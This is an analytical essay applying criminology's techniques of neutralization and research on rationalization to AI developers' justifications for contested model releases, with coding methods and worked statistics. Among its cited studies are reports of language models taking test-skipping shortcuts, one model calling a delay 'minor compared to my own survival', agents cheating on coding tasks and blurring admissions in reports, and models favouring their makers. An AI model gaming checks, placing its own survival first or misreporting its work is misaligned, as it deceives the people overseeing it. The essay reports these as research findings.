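# Techniques of neutralization in how AI developers justify contested deployments

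## What neutralization is and when the idea fits a company

Techniques of neutralization are justifications, such as "I didn't really hurt anybody" or "everyone does it," that let people break a rule they still believe in. The American sociologists Sykes and Matza introduced the term in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957) to explain juvenile delinquency. Criminologists have since applied it to violent crime, identity theft, cybercrime and white-collar crime (Dickinson and Jacques, *Drug Sellers’ Neutralizations of Guiltless Drug Sales*, 2019).

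The idea extends naturally to AI developers, who publish promises about how they will test and safeguard their models. When critics accuse them of breaking those promises, they give reasons for their decisions, and some of those reasons are good. An overseer (a regulator, court, board member, outside auditor or anyone else whose job is to judge the decision) needs a way to describe how a reason is used to defend the decision before judging how good it is.

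### Why people break rules they believe in

In the 1950s, a leading explanation of delinquency was that young offenders lived in a subculture whose morality made stealing the right thing to do. Sykes and Matza doubted it. They argued that someone who sincerely rejects a law reacts to punishment with indignation or a sense of martyrdom, as conscientious objectors did in the two world wars. Many delinquents instead showed guilt or shame, and they often admired honest people. They also had rules about who was an acceptable victim ("don't steal from friends"), which would be odd if they thought stealing was admirable. Sykes and Matza admitted that the evidence on guilt was mostly clinical or impressionistic, so their case was only suggestive.

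Sykes and Matza explain why people violate laws they believe in by first observing that hardly any norm is absolute. Norms are "qualified guides for action", with limits of time, place, person and circumstance. Killing an enemy is allowed in combat, for example, but not once the enemy is a prisoner. Criminal law recognizes some of these exceptions as defences, such as necessity, self-defence and insanity. On this account, delinquents still accept the rule but add further exceptions of the same form, which seem valid to them but not to the courts or society at large.

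### The techniques

The techniques are easier to follow when applied to a single AI case. AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set the safeguards a model needs before training or release, depending on its capabilities. With a new model they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model, what they found and what protections they added. Some also publish risk reports, which set out the company's overall argument that the danger from its models is acceptable. In this hypothetical case, a developer promises in its safety framework that outside testers will finish their work before any release, then releases a model with the tests half done. All company quotations below are invented for this case.

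Denial of responsibility is the claim that someone or something else caused or controlled the outcome. The delinquent blames unloving parents, bad companions or a slum neighbourhood. "Techniques of Neutralization" compares his view of himself to a billiard ball, moved by outside forces. A developer might write: "Our cloud partner set the launch date, and the testers started late."

In denial of injury, the speaker admits the act but claims that it caused no real harm and is unlikely to cause any. A car thief says he was "borrowing" the car, and a vandal calls the damage "mischief" because the owners can afford the repairs. An AI developer might say, "The model has been out for a month and we have seen no misuse."

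Denial of the victim takes two forms. In the first, the offender claims the injured person deserved it, as when a delinquent smashes a window to get back at an unfair teacher or robs a "crooked" shopkeeper. A developer might similarly say, "Anyone who came to harm had ignored our terms of use." In the second, the victim is absent, unknown or abstract, as often happens in property offences, so the offender is barely aware of them. This second form is probably the more common risk with AI, because on launch day nobody can name the people a model may hurt.

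Condemnation of the condemners shifts attention from the act to its critics. A delinquent might say that the police are corrupt or that teachers have favourites. Sykes and Matza describe the delinquent as having changed the subject of the conversation. A developer does the same by answering, "These complaints come from people who have predicted disaster for ten years."

The last of the original five techniques, the appeal to higher loyalties, is the claim that a more pressing duty or cause overrides the norm. The teenager must "never squeal on a friend", and faces a dilemma because they believe in both duties. The developer writes, "Patients cannot wait another month for what this model can do." In the 1957 paper, the loyalty is to a small group, such as a gang or a brother, and conflicts with the claims of the wider society. A company is more likely to invoke something bigger than itself.

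Later researchers added to the list, and Dickinson and Jacques trace three of the additions that matter most for AI:

- Minor (1981) described the defence of necessity, the claim that there was no acceptable alternative. In the AI industry the reason given is often that rivals would act anyway: "Another lab was going to ship the same thing that week."
- Coleman (2002) described the claim of normality, or denial of deviance, which presents the act as standard practice: "No lab waits for every outside test." *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), an experiment on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another, uses the same claim as its test message.
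- Klockars (1974) described the metaphor of the ledger, in which good deeds outweigh the bad one: "We have paid for more safety research than anyone."

The list of neutralization techniques is open-ended. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, collected 1,251 neutralizations from the literature and sorted them into 60 subtechniques. Other scholars have built typologies specifically for corporate statements, which become useful once there are many statements to code.

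Applying one of these labels to a statement means that the statement suspends a rule for one occasion, not that it is false. Sykes and Matza say they are interested in denial of responsibility because it deflects blame, whether or not it is valid, and they make the same point about attacks on critics. They also note that delinquents who blame their surroundings sound much like sociologists. Sometimes society agrees with the excuse, as it does with pranks and truancy. In the imagined case, the cloud partner may really have set the date, and perhaps nobody misused the model.

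### Before the act or after it

Sykes and Matza argued that offenders justify their acts beforehand as well as afterward, and that the earlier justification makes the act possible. A teenager, for example, dismisses the objection to taking a car and then takes it. The usual view was that justifications come after the act and protect the offender from blame.

Dickinson and Jacques report only limited evidence that people neutralize before their first offence of a given kind. They count Maruna and Copes, who reviewed five decades of the research in 2005, among the scholars who think neutralization more likely begins after a first offence, when it eases the guilt a person expects from the next one. On that view, the techniques explain why misconduct continues better than why it starts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which looks for the same techniques in language models'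 answers, summarizes Maruna and Copes's review as finding that neutralizations are common among offenders but that their causal role is still disputed.

Studies that follow the same young people over several years have not settled it.

- Morris and Copes (2012), in *Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of the Neutralization/Delinquency Relationship*, used one cohort of the Denver Youth Survey and found that accepting neutralizations predicted delinquency more robustly than delinquency predicted accepting them.
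- Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues (2014), in *Rationalizing Delinquency*, followed 626 young people in New Hampshire and found nearly the reverse: behaviour changed attitudes much more than attitudes changed behaviour. They measured attitudes toward delinquency, which may not be quite the same thing as neutralization.
- Ribeaud and Eisner (2015), in *The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression*, measured 1,032 children at about age 11 and again at nearly 14. Earlier neutralization had almost no effect on later aggression, or earlier aggression on later neutralization, yet at any one time the two were closely linked.

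But a two-year gap is too long to detect a justification whose effect plays out within a week, and Ribeaud and Eisner themselves conclude that the two depend on each other over the short term. I think each quickly affects the other, and the data do not rule this out.

The dispute over whether neutralization comes before or after the act matters less for an AI developer than for a teenager, because developers release models repeatedly. An excuse that a company writes after its spring release is available before its autumn one. So even if the techniques never lead to a first contested release, they deserve an overseer's attention as possible premises for the next decision.

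The timing dispute has also muddled the vocabulary. Kaptein and van Helvoort explain that "neutralization" originally meant a justification before the act and "rationalization" one after it, and that many writers now use the words interchangeably. It is more useful to an overseer to define neutralization by what a statement does to a rule, and rationalization as offering a reason that did not drive the decision, whether or not the speaker knows this. The opposite of rationalization is risk reasoning, in which people weigh evidence of harm and benefit in a way that could have changed what they did. A sentence can neutralize a norm and also report honest risk reasoning, and telling real reasons from pretexts requires separate tests.

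### When the speaker is a company

The psychologist Albert Bandura arrived at a similar list from a different starting point, and paid more attention to organisations. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he asked how people with ordinary moral standards switch off the self-reproach that normally restrains them. They can do this through how they describe the conduct, see their own part in it, treat its consequences or regard its victims. Bandura adds euphemism ("collateral damage") and flattering comparison to the techniques above, but has no obvious category for attacks on critics.

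Bandura gives a corporate example. After gun makers moved to more lethal pistols, an executive of their trade group compared the change to the fashion industry bringing out new products. The executive added that it was not the manufacturer's fault if criminals got hold of a gun. The second remark is a plain denial of responsibility, made on behalf of an industry.

Bandura also describes how organisations weaken people's sense of responsibility without anyone offering a justification. When work is divided, each person can focus on a part that looks harmless. Group decisions leave nobody feeling that the choice was theirs. Senior people avoid asking questions whose answers would incriminate them.

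The original theory, which was about teenagers, is harder to apply to companies because it deals largely with guilt, and a company can't feel guilt. Its employees may, but a launch post is poor evidence of what any of them feel. Engineers supply the test results, lawyers remove admissions, communications staff choose the wording, and an executive signs it. These people may believe different things, so there may be no single answer to what the company believed.

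Two parts of the theory still hold for companies. Sykes and Matza counted other people's disapproval alongside the offender's own, and companies face plenty of disapproval from others. They also held that ideas about responsibility are "cultural constructs and not merely idiosyncratic beliefs". The techniques are a shared vocabulary that press officers can learn as well as gang members can.

A company's justifications also reach further than a teenager's, because staff, directors, customers and regulators act on them. Once a developer has said publicly that a month without incidents proved an early release safe, the next product team can cite that statement when its own tests run late. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how the public safety documents of leading generative AI companies establish authority, responsibility and legitimacy. If such documents do establish these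 things, a justification in one of them helps determine who gets to say what counts as safe, whether or not its drafters were sincere.

### Breaches that nobody inside sees

Sometimes an organisation departs from a safety norm and offers no justification, because nobody inside thinks there is anything to justify. The standard case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew. Engineers at the company that built its booster rockets had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff.

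The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives of the Challenger case that NASA had a clear decision procedure and had followed it consistently, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke rules. Engineers knew about the trouble with the rubber seals in the boosters, but they kept applying fixes, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says that behaviour that looks deviant to outsiders "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

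People use neutralization to excuse breaking a rule they know applies to them, as when a teenager who takes a car says he "borrowed" it. The NASA managers thought they were following their rules, so they had no violation to neutralize.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI laboratories are vulnerable to the same drift, because commercial pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution and each release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve. Their evidence is mostly analogy with the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

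They observe that AI developers write, carry out and enforce the scaling policies meant to constrain them. Unlike a teenager, who cannot amend the law on car theft, a developer can revise its safety framework a week before launch, leaving no breach on paper.

Neutralization may also turn into normalization. A company that makes excuses for one half-tested release may, by the fifth, no longer see incomplete testing as unusual, and so leave the excuse out of its launch posts. An overseer who finds no excuses in a company's statements therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the company is following its rules or has forgotten them.

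### Three conditions for applying the idea

The idea of neutralization fits an AI release when the developer has accepted a norm, appears to breach it with the release, and makes a statement to reconcile the release with the norm.

An accepted norm is a specific rule, promise or standard that the developer has endorsed, for instance in its safety framework or in a commitment to a government. "We care about safety" is too vague to break. The breach need only be apparent, since the developer may turn out to have complied. A deployment is contested when others cite such a norm to oppose the release, expansion or continued operation of a system. In the bridging statement, the developer must uphold the rule while exempting this case. "We broke our promise and should not have" doesn't qualify because it claims no exemption, and "we no longer think this rule makes sense" doesn't qualify because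 it rejects the rule.

If a developer never accepted the norm its critics accuse it of breaking, its defense is a disagreement with them rather than a neutralization. Suppose a developer has always argued that anyone should be free to download its models, and has never promised otherwise. It releases a powerful model for anyone to download, critics call this reckless, and it replies that openness does more good than harm. The developer is suspending no rule of its own, even though its reply sounds like an appeal to higher loyalties. Its position is roughly that of the conscientious objector, and the critics have to win the argument on its merits. The same reply would be a neutralization if the developer had promised to check first whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon and then skipped the check.

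An excuse is not reliable evidence that the speaker accepts the norm. Kaptein and van Helvoort argue that someone who denies responsibility thereby acknowledges a violation, since otherwise there would be nothing to excuse. But Dickinson and Jacques interviewed 63 drug sellers in and around St. Louis and Atlanta, and those who sold soft drugs such as marijuana rarely expressed guilt about it. "I don't believe what I am doing is wrong," one said. Earlier research that they review found that sellers used the standard techniques anyway, and that other offenders without guilt used them to protect their self-image and their standing with others. To calm its critics and protect its own standing, a company may likewise say that the testers started late, even if it never agreed to wait for them. The overseer should therefore look for the promise in a document that predates the release.

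## Collecting a developer's statements and coding them

To find neutralizations reliably, an overseer needs a procedure that two people could follow separately and get much the same result. The overseer first records the exact wording of the norm the developer accepted, the document and version date it came from, and any exceptions it already contained. For the imagined developer that released a model with its outside tests half done, the norm is a sentence in its safety framework promising that outside testers will finish before any release. If the sentence says they will "normally" finish, the developer may not have broken its promise.

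The overseer should also save a copy of that version, because companies edit their websites. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing visions of ethical AI*, looked up old snapshots of OpenAI's pages in the Internet Archive. OpenAI first filed its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment", but by the time of the study listed it only under "Safety". A company can also change details that matter more than a topic label, such as a deadline or a risk threshold, without announcing it.

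### Gathering, dating and splitting the statements

Next the overseer collects everything the developer has said about the decision, including the launch post, the system card, the safety framework's changelog, court and securities filings, interviews and testimony to legislators. Schoultz and Flyghed (2019), in *From “We Didn’t Do It” to “We’ve Learned Our Lesson”*, did this for three Swedish companies. Critics accused the oil company Lundin Petroleum of taking part in crimes against humanity in Sudan, the paper maker Stora Enso of land grabbing, and the telecoms company Telia of bribery in Uzbekistan. Schoultz and Flyghed first gathered more than 300 of the companies' own publications, such as annual reports and press releases. They then searched a news archive for each company's name together with the alleged crimes and the countries involved. They kept only items in which the company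 itself made a statement, which added more than 500 items.

An overseer of an AI developer should collect statements starting from the date of the developer's promise, because some justifications come before anyone complains. Schoultz and Flyghed found that the companies they studied were already appealing to higher loyalties and denying knowledge of problems while they planned and carried out their projects. Each statement therefore needs a date and a note of whether it came before the decision, between the decision and the release, or after criticism began.

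The company's website alone is too narrow a source. De and colleagues searched the sites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety", took the top 25 results for each company and left out pieces by individual authors. This suited their study of official positions, but an overseer also wants the interview an executive gave on launch day, which may contain a reason that the lawyers removed from the company's post.

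The record of each statement also needs to include its audience, because the same company uses different words for different readers. Wilfley and colleagues found some form of the word "ethics" in 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website (3.8%) but in 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). If an overseer compares a launch post for one model with Senate testimony about another, any difference may come from the audience rather than the decision.

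The overseer then splits the statements into single claims. Suppose an executive of the imagined developer says, "We have seen no misuse, no lab waits for every outside test, and hospitals need this model now." That sentence contains a denial of injury, a denial of deviance and an appeal to higher loyalties, and checking each would require different evidence. The overseer keeps claims that fit no technique, such as "the testers will report in June", in order to calculate what share of the developer's claims are neutralizations. Coders should also see the surrounding sentences, since "we have seen no misuse" reads differently if the executive then admits that nobody has looked.

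### Two codebooks compared

A codebook is a list of labels with rules for applying them. Schoultz and Flyghed started theirs with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's categories for how governments deny human rights abuses, added more from research on white-collar crime and corporate crisis communication, and created new ones when nothing fitted. They count 13 main types and 25 neutralizations in all. But their summary table has 25 subtypes under five of the main types, plus eight main types with no subtypes, so a coder would choose among 33 labels.

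Several of these techniques are not on the usual list but apply well to AI companies. In "trust transfer", a company borrows the credibility of a respected organization. For example, a launch post might name a government testing institute without reporting what the institute found. In "scapegoating", the company blames one or two people, often former managers. In "spatial isolation", it admits the event but calls it an isolated incident.

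Kaptein and van Helvoort began by distinguishing between denying that one's behaviour was deviant and denying responsibility for it. They divided the first kind of denial into distorting the facts and negating the norm, and the second into blaming the circumstances and hiding behind oneself, for example by pleading a lack of self-control. They then sorted their 1,251 examples into these four categories, which they divided into 12 techniques and 60 subtechniques.

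Here is how the two codebooks would probably handle some invented claims about the half-tested release:

| Claim | Schoultz and Flyghed | Kaptein and van Helvoort |
|---|---|---|
| "We have seen no misuse." | Denial of harm | Distorting the facts |
| "Our cloud partner set the launch date." | Denial of responsibility | Blaming the circumstances |
| "No lab waits for every outside test." | Denial of deviance | Negating the norm |
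| "Hospitals need this model now." | Appeal to higher loyalty | Negating the norm |
| "We should have waited, and next time we will." | Partial acknowledgment | No category |
| "The testers will report in June." | No label | No category |

The first row shows a problem with Kaptein and van Helvoort's scheme, whose label is more loaded than Schoultz and Flyghed's. "We have seen no misuse" may be true, but a coder who files it under "distorting the facts" has judged it false before anyone has checked.

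Their codebook, by contrast, covers too much. It has labels for flat denials, apologies and complaints that a regulation is outdated, none of which claims an exception to a rule the speaker accepts. Schoultz and Flyghed say that their "avoidance" labels, such as referring questions to a lawyer, are not necessarily neutralizations. An overseer should keep these labels, because it is useful to know that a company apologized or refused to answer, but count them separately from neutralizations.

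Only Kaptein and van Helvoort report a test of whether other people can use their codebook. They picked 30 examples at random and asked nine academics and practitioners to assign each one to a subtechnique. The raters chose the same subtechnique as Kaptein and van Helvoort in 85% of cases and the same technique in 93%. These are good figures for a choice among 60 labels. But every example was already a neutralization, so the test did not measure whether raters can tell an excuse from an ordinary sentence, which is the harder job with a launch post.

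Schoultz and Flyghed's codebook is the better starting point for coding AI developers' statements because it came from real corporate statements, but it needs trimming because some labels overlap. They illustrate "bolstering", which means stressing the company's good record, with "Our presence has enabled peace in the region", and an appeal to the greater good with "Our business contributes to the economic growth of the country." Schoultz and Flyghed wrote both sentences as composites of several real statements. Even careful coders could easily confuse the two labels. A workable list for AI might have about a dozen labels: the eight techniques that matter most for AI, denial of knowledge, and separate labels for apologies, for rejecting the rule and for no neutralization. Each label should come with an example that fits and one that almost fits.

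### What mining and oil companies said when accused

Even that list would miss much of what companies do when someone accuses them. Maher, Neumann and Lykke (2021), in *Extracting Legitimacy*, coded 162 replies that ten extractive companies gave over 14 years to accusations of human rights abuses. The accusations came from the records of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The researchers started with four categories from a 1989 framework for corporate responses:

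- A denial says that the event did not happen or that the company did not cause it.
- An excuse says that the company had too little control to be held responsible.
- A justification accepts responsibility but says that the accusers are judging by the wrong standard.
- A concession accepts the accusation.

As they read, they added self-promotion and evasion, by which they mean refusing to engage with the accusation at all.

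Self-promotion was the most common response, appearing in 118 of the 162 replies (73%). Justifications appeared in 71 replies, evasion in 69, denials in 67, excuses in 49 and concessions in 45. These add up to more than 162 because one reply could receive several codes, with an average of about 2.6. Of the 71 replies with a justification, 51 appealed to the company's legal rights, 18 appealed to higher loyalties, 15 attacked the accusers' motives, 12 argued that acting differently would have done more harm, and five said that other companies did the same.

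An overseer using only the original four categories would have had no label for self-promotion, the most common response, or for the 43% of replies that dodged the question. The AI codebook therefore needs labels for both. Coders can easily overlook evasion when they work claim by claim, because they have to notice that a claim is missing. They have to check each statement against the accusation and record whether the statement answers it.

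The proportions may not carry over to AI. Appeals to legal rights are probably less useful to an AI developer when critics accuse it of breaking its own published promise rather than a law. The claim that "everyone does it" could be more common in an industry where a few companies watch each other's releases closely.

An overseer also can't tell from the figures whether evasion is a sign of guilt. All 162 replies answered an accusation, and a company that had done nothing wrong would have denied the accusation and praised its own record too.

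### How far two coders agree

A second person should code the same claims without seeing the first coder's labels. Ideally, someone else first replaces the names of companies and models with placeholders, and neither coder knows which releases critics have contested.

Suppose the two coders go through 100 claims and decide whether each is a denial of injury. Each marks 30 of them, and they agree on 80 of the 100. That sounds high, but they would often agree even if they were labelling at random. The chance that both say yes is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that both say no is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.58 of the claims. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved:

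kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually call 0.52 moderate.

The coders disagreed on 20 claims, so each must have marked 10 that the other did not, and both marked another 20. At least one of them saw a denial of injury in 40 claims, and they agreed on only half of those. The overseer can therefore say that denials of injury are a regular part of this developer's defence, making up between a fifth and two fifths of its claims. But the overseer can't base a finding on any one of the 20 disputed claims, or conclude much from a rise from 30% for one release to 35% for the next.

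Raw agreement is even more misleading for rare techniques. If each coder had marked only 10 claims and they still agreed on 80, they would have marked none of the same claims, and kappa would be slightly below zero. So the overseer should calculate kappa separately for each technique.

When kappa is low, the rule for the label is often unclear. The coders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rule and test it on a fresh batch of claims. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, since two coders with the same prejudice against a company can agree perfectly on wrong labels.

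### Why the overseer needs a comparison sample

Someone who looks for neutralizations only in the statements of suspected rule-breakers will find plenty, because nearly any explanation resembles one of the techniques. Suppose coders find a denial of injury, such as "We have seen no serious misuse", in 12 of 20 launch posts for contested releases. If they also found one in 11 of 20 posts for releases that nobody objected to, the denial would be a stock phrase of launch posts. If they found one in only two of those posts, the denial would be associated with contested releases, though it might still be true.

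The best comparison is with decisions not to deploy, such as releases the same developer delayed or cancelled. The developer also has to explain a delay to customers and investors, so it has reason to justify itself in both cases. The overseer should match the two sets of cases by audience and, as far as possible, by date, and should choose them before reading any of the statements. There may be few suitable cases, since a company can drop a model without ever announcing it.

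Experiments on AI models show why the choice of comparison matters. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, language models faced workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. The researchers told the models to assume human impulses such as stress and frustration. Among the three models that ever took a shortcut, shortcut answers contained an average of 3.23 techniques of neutralization, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. But a model that turns down a shortcut has nothing to excuse, so a large gap was almost guaranteed.

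*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* has a stricter design. It compares cheating agents that heard a peer say "everyone does it" with cheating agents whose peer said nothing, to see which group uses that excuse more in its own words. Both groups have something to explain, just as a developer has something to explain whether it releases a model or holds it back.

### Coding with language models

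Language models can do much of the work of coding hundreds of documents. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* is also the best evidence on how well they do it. In that study, two models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded answers using a written codebook of seven techniques, without seeing what kind of pressure each answer had been given under. A doctoral student then coded 141 of the answers without seeing the models' labels, and settled the disagreements between the models.

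The two models agreed well, with kappas from 0.64 for condemnation of the condemners to 0.94 for the defence of necessity, all above the 0.52 in the worked example. Across the techniques, the student agreed with each model (0.81 and 0.82) almost as closely as the models agreed with each other (0.87). The models agreed least about attacks on critics, which Claude rarely marked. The student upheld 11 of the 12 disputed codes of that kind, so an overseer relying on Claude alone would have undercounted these attacks.

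The researchers also reported their main result under different counting rules, which is a good practice to copy. Shortcut answers contained 146 times as many techniques as honest ones after the student had settled the disputes, 141 times as many when only codes assigned by both models counted, and 32 times as many when a code from either model was enough. The conclusion held under all three rules, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how strict the coding was.

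Company statements will probably be harder to code. The models in this study gave frank justifications. DeepSeek, for example, called a one-day delay "minor compared to my own survival", which combines denial of injury with a plea of necessity. Few launch posts reviewed by a lawyer are this easy to code, so the overseer should have a person check a sample of the developer's own statements rather than assume that agreement will be as high as it was here.

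Keyword searches are a poor substitute for reading a developer's statements, because corporate writers are good at bland phrases that such searches miss. In another part of the study, AI agents cheated on coding tasks, and the researchers measured how often the agents admitted it in their reports. A keyword search found 95 reports with an admission. Two language models that read the reports found 259 that disclosed the problem at least partly, because many agents had used bland phrases such as "compatibility value".

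A model may also be too lenient toward the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from four of the companies were more favourable about their own makers' controversies than the general pattern predicted. On a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism, the effect was about 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no such effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

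Finke and Casper also tested whether the models that scored the answers favoured their own makers, and detected no favouritism. These models followed a detailed scoring guide, and the company in each story was identified. Coding with a codebook is much closer to this task than to chatting about the news, so the bias may be small in practice. However, the scoring models were evaluating another model's answers, and Finke and Casper did not test whether a model is biased when it codes its maker's own words, such as a launch post.

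The precautions take little effort. The overseer can use models from at least two companies, neither of them the developer under review, and hide the company names in the text. The overseer can also run some statements twice with the company names swapped, since any change in the codes would directly reveal a bias. Finke and Casper suggest that researchers use systems from more than one company for politically sensitive annotation, or no AI at all.

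### What studies of AI companies' language have coded

Researchers have analysed many of AI companies' statements about ethics and safety, mostly by counting words or coding broad themes. They did not compare a promise with a release that seemed to break it and then code the company's explanation.

In 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, users, governments and civil society, while leaving it unclear who would answer for actual harm. Schoultz and Flyghed call something similar "diffusion of responsibility". But De and colleagues coded for themes such as "Developer Responsibility", "Mitigation Measures" and "Cautious Innovation", not for techniques of neutralization. Saying that users share responsibility for safety is an excuse only once someone has accused the company of breaking a particular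 promise. De and colleagues also found that the companies made many commitments, such as testing models before release. Those passages may be the most useful part of the material for an overseer, who can draw from them the norms the companies have accepted.

Wilfley and colleagues counted words in OpenAI's output from December 2015 to July 2025. In 2024, its web articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and forms of "ethics" seven times. The researchers conclude that this is evidence of ethics-washing, in which a company uses talk of ethics to protect its reputation without letting it constrain decisions. The counts don't establish that, because how often a company uses the word "ethics" doesn't determine whether it keeps its promises.

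*Rizika umělé inteligence v diskurzu technologických firem* (2026), a Czech master's thesis on AI companies' treatment of risk, probably comes closest to a study of neutralization. It analyses 143 texts from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to examine how the companies push criticism aside or adopt it as their own. It mainly finds that they do both at once, taking over the language of AI risk while leaving out the criticisms that could threaten their position. This is subtler than attacking critics' motives, and a codebook built on the classic techniques would miss it. However, the thesis covers responses to criticism in general, not how a company defends a particular decision.

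According to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson found a "striking disconnect" between what the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok say about responsible AI and what they do. Such a gap can help show that a company has apparently broken a norm, which is the starting point for coding its excuses. At least one thesis, Myroniuk's *Crisis Communication of Big Tech Firms During AI-Related Ethical Scandals* (2026), examines how companies respond to AI scandals.

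An overseer who starts coding statements now will probably find no published figures for how often AI developers use each technique, in either contested or ordinary releases, so the comparison sample has to supply that baseline.

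## Tests that separate rationalization from risk reasoning

Suppose critics ask a developer why it released its model with outside testing half done, and it answers, "The remaining tests were unlikely to find anything serious." A researcher classifying the answer could label it a denial of injury. But an overseer can't tell from that label whether anyone at the company had estimated what the remaining tests would find, or whether someone came up with the answer after management had set the launch date.

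### Why wording proves little

An honest developer and a rationalizing one could both write that sentence. An overseer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change their view. They multiply their prior odds that the developer is rationalizing by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sentence is if the developer is rationalizing than if it is not.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the overseer starts from even odds, and 90% of rationalizing developers would use the sentence, against 70% of honest ones:

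likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.3

probability of rationalization = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.70) ≈ 56%

Now suppose the overseer learns something else, that nobody at the company wrote the reason down until after the decision. Say that this is true of 50% of rationalizing developers and 10% of honest ones:

likelihood ratio = 0.50 / 0.10 = 5

probability of rationalization = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10) ≈ 83%

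The second trait is less common among rationalizers than the sentence is, but it is much better evidence of rationalization because honest developers so rarely have it. To judge a statement, an overseer has to compare how likely a guilty company is to make it with how likely an honest one is.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the overseer had begun by thinking rationalization only 20% likely, the late record would raise that to 56%, no higher than the sentence alone would raise it from even odds. Finding an early record would lower the probability from 50% to 36%, but it wouldn't clear the company, since half of the rationalizers have one.

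Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent findings, each with a ratio of 5, would give odds of 25 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If both findings come from the same late memo, the second adds almost nothing.

### What psychologists and philosophers mean by rationalization

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Their search is biased because they recall facts and choose statistical rules that support that conclusion, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to different ones. Kunda found, for example, that women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. The difference appeared only when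 the article described the risks as serious, and men showed no such difference.

Another experiment that Kunda describes is closer to a developer's situation. Participants decided how many athletic competitions they would need to watch before predicting the final rankings. Those who expected watching to be hard work were the ones who believed that predictions improve sharply with each extra competition, which let them settle for a small sample. A developer that finds each week of testing expensive has a similar motive to conclude that half the tests are enough. Kunda cautions that the prospect of hard work may have made people think harder.

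Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, say that a person rationalizes when something that is no evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, leads them to favour it and then distorts their search for reasons. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. Dana thinks that the seller is a fool, that his papers were wet last week, and that almost everyone keeps incorrect change. These are versions of denial of the victim and denial of deviance, and Dana believes them. If someone else had received the $20, Dana would have thought it plainly wrong to keep it.

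People can rationalize sincerely. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition even requires sincerity, so it excludes deliberate lies. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from rationalizing either. In experiments they review, professional philosophers were at least as likely as other people to endorse principles that fit judgments the researchers had manipulated. The definition used here also covers deliberate lies, because an overseer working from documents often can't tell whether someone is lying or self-deceived.

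Rationalizing can also be useful. An infant who backs away from a drop acts on instinct, and may later conclude that heights are dangerous. Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that the infant didn't hold this belief when it backed away, but that the belief is true because natural selection shaped the instinct. Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction" that turns the information stored in instincts, habits and social norms into beliefs people can reason with. Similarly, an experienced safety team might hold back a model because something seems wrong, and only later work out a useful reason.

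But the benefit of rationalizing depends on where the impulse came from. Cushman accepts that inventing beliefs to fit a plain mistake would only spread the mistake. An urge to launch before a competitor comes from commercial pressure, which favors early releases whether or not they are safe, so a reason invented to fit that urge carries little information about safety.

An overseer shouldn't presume rationalization either. The psychologist Tom Stafford replied to Cushman with a commentary titled *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that quickly accusing others of rationalizing can itself be a way of dismissing their views.

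### What it means for an organization

A company has no single mind in which to look for a motive, so rationalization has to be defined by how the company reached its decision. A stated reason is a rationalization if the people with power over the decision never weighed it and would have decided the same way without it. This holds even if some of them believe the reason.

The clearest documented example comes from a government. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Commerce's decision to put a citizenship question back on the census. The Secretary's only stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal papers showed that the Secretary had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of any interest in voting rights. The Secretary's policy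 director didn't know why the Secretary wanted the question but thought the job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried and failed to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office. Justice's Civil Rights Division showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff helped draft its letter requesting the data.

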